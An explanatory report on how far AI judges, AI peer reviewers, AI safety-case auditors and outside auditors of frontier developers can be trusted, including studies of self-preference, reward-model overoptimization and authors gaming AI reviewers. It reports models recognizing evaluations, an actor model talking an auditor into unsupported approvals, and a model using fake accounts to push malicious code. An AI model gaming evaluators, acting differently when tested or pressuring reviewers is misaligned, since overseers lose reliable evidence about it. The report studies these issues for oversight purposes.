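Later studies tried to control for the quality of the answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the score a judge gave its own answer with a "gold" judgment of the answer's quality, and counted only the difference as bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank outside judges gave the same answer, so that a high rank due to quality would not count as bias.

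Another problem is that a model that got a question wrong will often misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the comparison. Self-preference is how much more likely the judge was to choose its own answer than the replacement.

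They reran four earlier studies in this way, including the one on news summaries, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the self-preference in the original measurements exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the variation.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer, % | Excess over the control, percentage points |
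|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weak news summaries than other models' weak summaries, the opposite of what the 2024 study would suggest. That result comes from only 59 cases, and another AI model decided which summaries were better. The large excesses on MMLU are harder to dismiss. Larger models tended to show more self-preference, which is a concern because testers usually choose large models as judges. But the models in this study were all much older than the judges in the Intelligence Index.

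When a judge's verdicts are used to rank models, the relevant figure is how much more often it passes bad answers from its own maker's models than from others. A judge that passes everyone's bad answers at the same rate doesn't favor its maker. But any undeserved pass is a problem when the verdicts are used to decide whether a model is safe enough, so the overall rate matters there.

Even a modest bias can change a ranking. Suppose a judge adds 6 percentage points to its maker's chance of winning close comparisons. On a scale like Arena's, where one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points, the maker gains about 43 rating points. If the judge gives only a third of the verdicts and the other two judges are neutral, the advantage falls to about 14 points. But if all three judges have the same bias, each of their makers gets roughly this 14-point advantage over companies with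 no judge on the panel.

### Errors that judges share with the models they judge

A judge model may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates, even if a different company made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

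Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they had the same maker. On the first leaderboard, having the same maker raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the second, having the same maker raised agreement by about 7 points. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps, but sometimes only a little.

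Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, including 55 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on another 15. If they share a wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge wrongly accepts 9 answers and gives the model a score of 64. If they shared wrong answers at the random rate of one in three, the judge would wrongly accept 5 and the score would be 60, which happens to be correct.

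A better model might be right on 95 questions, including 79 of the 80 that the judge gets right. The judge rejects the model's 16 other correct answers, so even if it accepts two or three mistakes they share, the model scores only about 81. A judge without an answer key can't properly measure a model more accurate than itself. This is a serious limitation for tests of the newest models, though a judge may recognize a good argument for an answer it would not have found itself.

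*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures similarity in a way that also accounts for models' accuracy and the probabilities they assign to each option. It too finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favor models similar to themselves. If this continues, the judges that agree best with people may also share the most mistakes with the models they judge. Adding more judges would then be of limited use, as in the panel where nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

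### Judges and the models trained on their outputs

Developers often train a smaller student model on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model later serves as a judge, it may favor the student's answers because they resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a clear bias of this kind in each judge it tested. The bias was larger for smaller students and especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

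Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent a judge from favoring its students (models trained on its output), because their text still resembles the judge's. Excluding the judge's own maker from a ranking doesn't prevent it either, because a student may belong to another company. To identify the students, testers would have to know each developer's training data, which many developers keep secret. Some of the students' high scores may also be deserved, since imitating a stronger model can improve a weaker one.

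The student's developer may gain from this without planning to. But a developer that knows which judge a benchmark uses could also choose training data to suit that judge, which would be a form of building to the model.

### Optimizing against a judge

The most direct way to build to the model is to search for answers the judge scores highly. A developer can have a model write n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. An arranger using S&P's software had to find real mortgages for the pool, but a model can produce thousands of candidate answers at little cost.

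In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how selecting answers with an imperfect judge affects their quality. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained smaller judges on them. They then selected answers with the smaller judges and scored those answers with the large model. Both scores rose at first, but with more selection the large model's score eventually fell while the small judge's kept rising.

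Their formula uses a distance d, the square root of the divergence between the selected answers and the starting model's usual ones. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. True quality, compared with that of the starting model, is then

d(a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the judge. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b). The table takes a = 1 and b = 0.25 for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True quality |
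|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The judge's score grows roughly in line with d, so it is highest in the last row. Yet the top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is only about as good as the top-scoring answer out of 4. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

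Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the judge had learned from. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The rating agencies' models had a similar weakness on pools that arrangers designed. Random error in the judge's scores can't explain the fall, because it would inflate the winning score, as in rating shopping, but true quality would still rise on average.

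Quality held up better under heavy selection when the judge was larger, and more training data also helped. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the judge on fresh human comparisons along the way should also raise the final quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, so the problem persists even without a separate judge.

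Newer work suggests that judges improve slowly with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated a 70-billion-parameter judge as the truth and trained smaller judges on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true quality reachable with the smaller judges grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%. The law fitted judges of three sizes, although a plain logarithm fitted the smallest about equally well.

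The trained judges in these two experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how much selection a frontier model could withstand as a judge. The peak probably comes later with a stronger judge, but a stronger model can also produce more unusual answers. People have already raised AI judges' scores without giving better answers.

### What AI judges make easier

AI judges are cheap. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, cost $5 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) in April 2026. At that price, 10,000 comparisons of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $100, and with GPT-4o mini they would cost about $3. A tester can afford to run every comparison in both orders, or with several versions of the instructions, to see whether the verdict changes.

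An AI judge can assess the same answer a hundred times with different names attached. Nobody could run this kind of experiment on the rating agencies, because an agency can't forget who issued a bond and rate it again. The control group for self-preference was an experiment of this kind.

Testers can also keep using the same version of a judge. Artificial Analysis still grades one health benchmark with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so a change in scores can't come from a change of judge. This works only while the judge's maker keeps that version available, and it gives developers more time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Results are hard to compare when testers use different judges. On the benchmark GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI judge, while the benchmark's creator, Surge AI, uses a Google one. The two companies also prepare the documents differently, and Artificial Analysis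 warns against comparing their scores directly.

Perhaps the greatest advantage is that testers can plant cases where the correct verdict is known. For example, they can give a judge two identical answers and check that it has no preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) combined such tests with tests of whether the verdicts were useful for the task. In one experiment, the judging set-up passed every test with identical answers but failed both strict tests of usefulness, so a judge can be free of an obvious bias and still not be good enough.

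Planted errors are a harder test for an AI judge. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but the kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A hospital that had tested the judge only on unaltered concepts would have trusted it far too much.

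## AI reviewers of research and safety cases

A tester can alter a medical concept and see at once whether an AI judge notices. There is no such quick check for an AI's overall verdict on a research paper or safety case, because both are long arguments with no answer key. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which judgments of research ideas often flipped once someone had done the research. An AI evaluator's approval of a paper or safety case is therefore like a bond rating, in that nobody can quickly confirm it is right.

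Human reviewers don't provide a reliable standard either. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees judge some of the same papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, as Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) recount in *Review Arcade*.

### Trials at conferences

AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human reviews.

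The system examined each paper in five stages, looking for faults in its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so people still made the decisions.

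In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

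People can like a review that misses the main problem, so Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert one flaw into each of 783 copies of published papers. The five-stage system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on significance, at 45%, which fits the complaints in the survey. The test counted only the flaws the system caught, so it doesn't show how often the system would criticize something that was fine. Since one system read every paper at the conference, it would tend to miss the same kinds of flaws in all of them.

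*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, in which AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. The team randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 meeting to receive feedback, which mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though the writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions.

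The feedback had little effect on decisions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, and the difference was not statistically significant. That is reassuring if the aim was to improve reviews without having a model determine which papers get published.

### Rules that reviewers ignore

Machine learning conferences have not settled on a common policy for AI use in peer review. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR let reviewers use language models to write reviews. ICML let authors choose between a ban and a policy that allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and polish their reviews.

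The ban was hard to enforce. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who broke it. The organizers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of submissions. But *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that in a randomized comparison at the same conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. The 1% and 22.5% figures have different denominators, but they suggest that most of the banned use went undetected. The comparison also found that which policy reviewers were assigned had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is weak evidence that AI help is harmless, because many reviewers under the ban had used it.

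Two other conferences designed experiments for 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help from a model. Senior reviewers then judge the results without knowing which group produced them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows authors an AI review that plays no part in the decision. Authors see it only after they have answered the human reviews, and are asked whether it was accurate.

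### How much AI reviewers agree with one another

Conferences also receive AI-generated reviews they did not request. Baumann and colleagues used labels from an AI-text detector to count 15,899 fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21% of the total.

AI reviewers then scored 60 papers from the conference. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores but 0.49 with one another. Human reviewers' scores correlated at only about 0.14 with one another in a subsample, so the low correlation between AI and human scores is weak evidence against the AI reviewers. The correlation among the AI reviewers is more troubling, because an editor who consults three of them may get little more than one opinion.

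The wording of the AI reviews was repetitive too. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. AI reviewers also gave higher scores, with GPT models averaging 7.3 out of ten and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people.

High agreement among AI reviewers might mean that they judge quality more accurately than people do. Baumann and colleagues tested how informative the scores were on 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores put the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores about 71%. This favors the human reviewers, but not decisively, because people made the final decisions after reading the human reviews, and most papers probably had more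 human scores than AI scores to average.

Baumann and colleagues object mainly that AI reviewers, like AI judges, make the same errors as one another, while human reviewers make different ones. If one human reviewer carelessly misses a flaw, the next may easily see it, but a rewrite that appeals to one AI reviewer may appeal to all of them.

### Running the reviewer before submitting

An author who can use the reviewer's model is in a similar position to a bank with a copy of S&P's CDO software. The author can submit the draft to the model, read its objections, revise and try again before any editor sees the paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* points out that authors are the only party with no rules restricting their use of such checks. Often the result is a better paper, but if the score rises and the research does not improve, the author is building to the model.

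Baumann and colleagues tested this with the 60 ICLR papers. They gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked for a rewrite. The rewrites included no new experiments, and no person checked the changes. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. The rewrites added hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and emphatic words such as "robust". Most of the more substantial changes were invented interpretations that the results didn't support.

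GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which is consistent with self-preference. But Claude's scores also rose more often than they fell, so using another company's model as the reviewer would have reduced the gain without removing it.

Hatzel and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. They took 984 papers from a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences and used one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, to both review and edit them. This setup most favors the author, who knows the reviewer's exact model and prompt. The model revised each paper up to ten times in response to new reviews. The table compares the final score with the first one.

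| Permitted changes | Score rose, % | Unchanged, % | Score fell, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reviewer only scored the paper again) | 27 | 45 | 28 |
| Prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31 | 44 | 25 |
| Anything, including invented results | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36 | 42 | 22 |

The first row is essential because more than a quarter of the papers scored higher without any change. Cosmetic editing raised that share by only 9 percentage points and reduced the share that scored lower by 6. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower.

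Allowing the editor to cheat helped less than cosmetic editing did. The editor rarely invented evidence even when the prompt allowed it, perhaps because of its safety training. It mostly added detail to the methods, which may have introduced contradictions that the reviewer noticed.

Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect from the prompt they adapted from Baumann and colleagues. However, they had removed instructions that might encourage deeper changes and used different models, so they were not repeating the same test. Together, the two papers suggest that rewriting can raise AI scores, but that the size of the increase depends heavily on the set-up.

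The randomness of AI reviewers gives some protection against gaming. An arranger could use S&P's software to find out whether a deal would pass. By contrast, when four open-weight models reviewed the same paper three times with the same prompt, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. An author can therefore learn what tends to score well, but can't be sure what score a particular review will give. The randomness is also unfair to honest authors, but a conference that averaged several runs to be fairer would make its scores easier to predict.

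Neither experiment shows whether the rewritten papers were better. They may have been, because clearer writing is a real improvement and some of the cosmetic edits reorganized whole passages. Hatzel and colleagues say the best test would be to have people review both versions, but neither group did this. If human reviewers also preferred the rewrites, the higher AI scores would be partly deserved.

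The experiments show what authors could gain but not how many are trying to gain it. Some other evidence suggests that people write for machine readers. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a 2023 study that found companies revise their financial disclosures once they know machines read them. Some researchers have also put text aimed at AI reviewers into their papers.

A conference has to decide how much to reveal about its AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues want organizers to publish the prompts and model versions so that outsiders can look for biases. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* advises journals to keep the prompt and the model under their own control. Rating agencies faced the same choice about their methods. Publishing the prompt after the decisions would give auditors most of what they need, but authors could use it to game next year's reviewer unless the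 conference changed that reviewer.

### Choosing between safety proposals

AI companies may soon rely on models to choose which safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model picks the better proposal, and the test compares its choice with the preferences of experienced researchers.

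Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and the hard part was finding labels that people agreed on. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, close to chance. It rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77%.

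The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This is barely distinguishable from chance and clearly below the human estimate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at other work evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

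The filtering makes the result more striking because it left the pairs that people had found fairly clear. Pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question may partly explain the result. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, which were same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in same-question pairs models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question.

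The comparison with people is rough. Baig and colleagues got the 77% figure by drawing a random researcher's score for each proposal and checking which was higher. When they counted only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%, but there were just 50 such pairs. One commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels are still opinions because nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right.

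Models that are good at finding technical errors may therefore be poor at judging whether the work matters, as AAAI's participants also complained. A safety case needs both kinds of judgment, because the evaluator has to check each step and decide whether the developer has left out the most important danger.

### Checking a developer's own argument

Little published evidence exists on AI as a judge of safety cases. The four models that reviewed safety arguments in *LLMs as Judges* found real defects but also reported some that did not exist. Developers of the most capable models now write long risk reports that serve a similar purpose to safety cases and raise further problems for an AI reviewer.

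An AI reviewer may not have access to all the evidence. The public version of Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview contains redactions. The company showed the removed text to an internal team that stress-tests its arguments and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. An AI system that read only the public report could check whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but it couldn't check the removed evidence.

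The evaluator may also belong to the class of systems under suspicion. The report considers whether a model with broad access inside an organization could tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Checking a safety case is safety research, so if a developer gave that job to the model being assessed, or to a closely related one, the check would depend partly on the conclusion it was supposed to test.

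### An auditor that hears the other side

Reviewers of a safety case normally discuss their objections with the developer, as rating analysts did with arrangers. Rohit Krishnan used 150 constructed cases to test how a reply to an AI auditor's objections affects the auditor (*Who Audits the Auditors?*, Strange Loop Canon, 2026). The cases concerned purchasing decisions, requests for access to systems, and model cards, which disclose a model's performance and limits. They are much shorter than a safety case but share its basic form of a claim, a standard and some evidence.

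Krishnan built every case so that the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required. One AI system, the actor, prepared a file supporting its decision. Another, the auditor, read the file and gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained new evidence that the rules allowed.

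In one case the actor wanted to certify a model that had met its overall target but did worse for a group of small-business customers. Under the policy, such a weakness mattered unless the actor had disclosed it or had an approved plan to reduce it. The auditor noticed the gap at first. The actor conceded the point but argued that it would be reasonable to certify the model with a disclosure and that later tests could address the weakness. The actor gave no new evidence, but such replies sometimes persuaded the auditor.

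When the actor could not reply, the auditor falsely approved none of 25 cases. When the actor could reply, 12% of verdicts changed from an objection to approval, sometimes with caveats, although the reply added no evidence. Krishnan then told the auditor to stay independent and not to let confidence, urgency or a polished explanation replace evidence. This cut the share of changed verdicts to 4%. Total false approvals, including those the reply hadn't caused, fell from about 11% to about 5%.

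The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, especially when the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. An actor that knows which point is unresolved can aim its reply at it. But a developer needs to know an auditor's reasons to fix a real fault.

These samples are small. If the true rate of false approval without a reply had been 12%, the auditor would still have had about a 4% chance of making none in 25 cases. Krishnan doesn't give the number of cases behind the 12% and 4% false-approval rates. Even with 50 cases each, those rates would mean six false approvals and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment appeared on a blog, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

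The experiment also did not test whether auditors withdraw mistaken objections. Every case deserved an objection, so a reply could only do harm. In practice, auditors sometimes object because they have misread something, and a reply that points to the right page should change the verdict even though it adds no new evidence. An auditor that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly in this experiment, but it would have been a bad auditor because it would never correct its misreadings.

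Krishnan suggests a rule to separate the two situations. If the auditor has objected that a requirement lacks support, it may approve only if the actor supplies the missing evidence or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. Krishnan admits that this is strict and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as new evidence. Rating agencies have a similar duty to explain departures from a model's result and sometimes break it, but an AI auditor's software could block any approval that lacks the required explanation.

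The actor paid no fee and couldn't hire another auditor, so commercial pressure can't explain the changed verdicts. Rating agencies had a financial reason to accept a client's arguments, but an AI auditor may accept them without one, and changing who pays for the audit would not prevent that.

### When the model recognizes the test

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests of how the model behaves. Unlike a bond being rated, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

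A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and believing it may not change how the model behaves. But in the worst case, a certificate could be much weaker than it appears. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If every test is informative, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehavior in similar situations is below 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in that case rises to about 7%.

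Those 40 runs may also be the wrong ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. It did so most often in the scenarios most important for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. The 29% and the 96% come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

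Whether a model's good behavior in tests carries over to real use depends on how much more often it suspects a test during testing than in real use. If it suspected one 96% of the time in both, its good behavior would carry over. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found them close to chance at telling AISI's simulated tests from real use. This is encouraging for those tests, but the models were older and less capable than the one in the December finding.

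Test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognized the test. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, which would justify more trust in them, or they may have recognized the test, which would make its results less reliable.

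Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluations are less reliable as evidence when models recognize that they are being tested, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding this recognition. Adding evaluators doesn't help if the model recognizes all their tests, because each will then report the same good behavior. The evaluators would share an error, as the rating agencies did about house prices, but this error would come from the model being tested.

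Such tests can still support a certificate that the model is able to behave safely and did so under stated conditions. Without further evidence, they can't support a claim that it will do the same when it believes nobody is checking. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on test recognition. An AI evaluator that checks only whether a safety case's conclusions follow from its test results would miss this problem.

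## Outside auditors for frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still mostly decide which outsiders assess them and what those outsiders may see. In 2026 the White House and members of Congress proposed more formal arrangements, but developers would still choose their auditors, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies.

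### Who assesses developers now

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the most active outside assessors. According to its *Updates* page, in the year to November 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and looked for ways around both companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. Apollo Research has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

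Governments also test models. The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House later completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. In August it would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

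METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026 and says it took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment. It therefore has no fee to lose by being strict, but it could lose the access that developers grant voluntarily. In the earlier condition for honesty, p × L > g, the gain from leniency (g) would be continued access instead of money.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

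In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors had. Anthropic supplied the team's six members with computers and office space, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial requirements, but it depends on Anthropic for the access and facilities it needs to do this work.

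On November 5 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

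METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines many benchmarks showed a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Other analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

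Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential and might help competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

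Before 2008, a bank could keep an unwanted rating secret. Anthropic could not keep METR's conclusions secret, but it controlled most of the evidence for them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. Heavy redaction can sometimes be avoided. In the earlier report on four companies, METR found that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. But that report was about the risk of misaligned AI agents, and information about the pace of a company's research is probably more useful to its rivals.

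METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential reports. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

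METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample. Anthropic expanded METR's access five months later, so METR has so far kept its access despite the critical review.

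In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

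The critical reviews are some evidence that these ties have not softened METR's conclusions. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement if METR were about to publish something much more damaging, so the objection about authority remains.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord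 creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to the following dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls |
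| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor may therefore start work a month before any minimum standards exist to check. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

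The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to an audit that left out major risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications and accreditation that the article recommends. The SEC's early test for rating agencies also favored established firms. But Desai is right about the gap, because nothing in the accord stops a company from approaching several auditors and hiring the most accommodating one.

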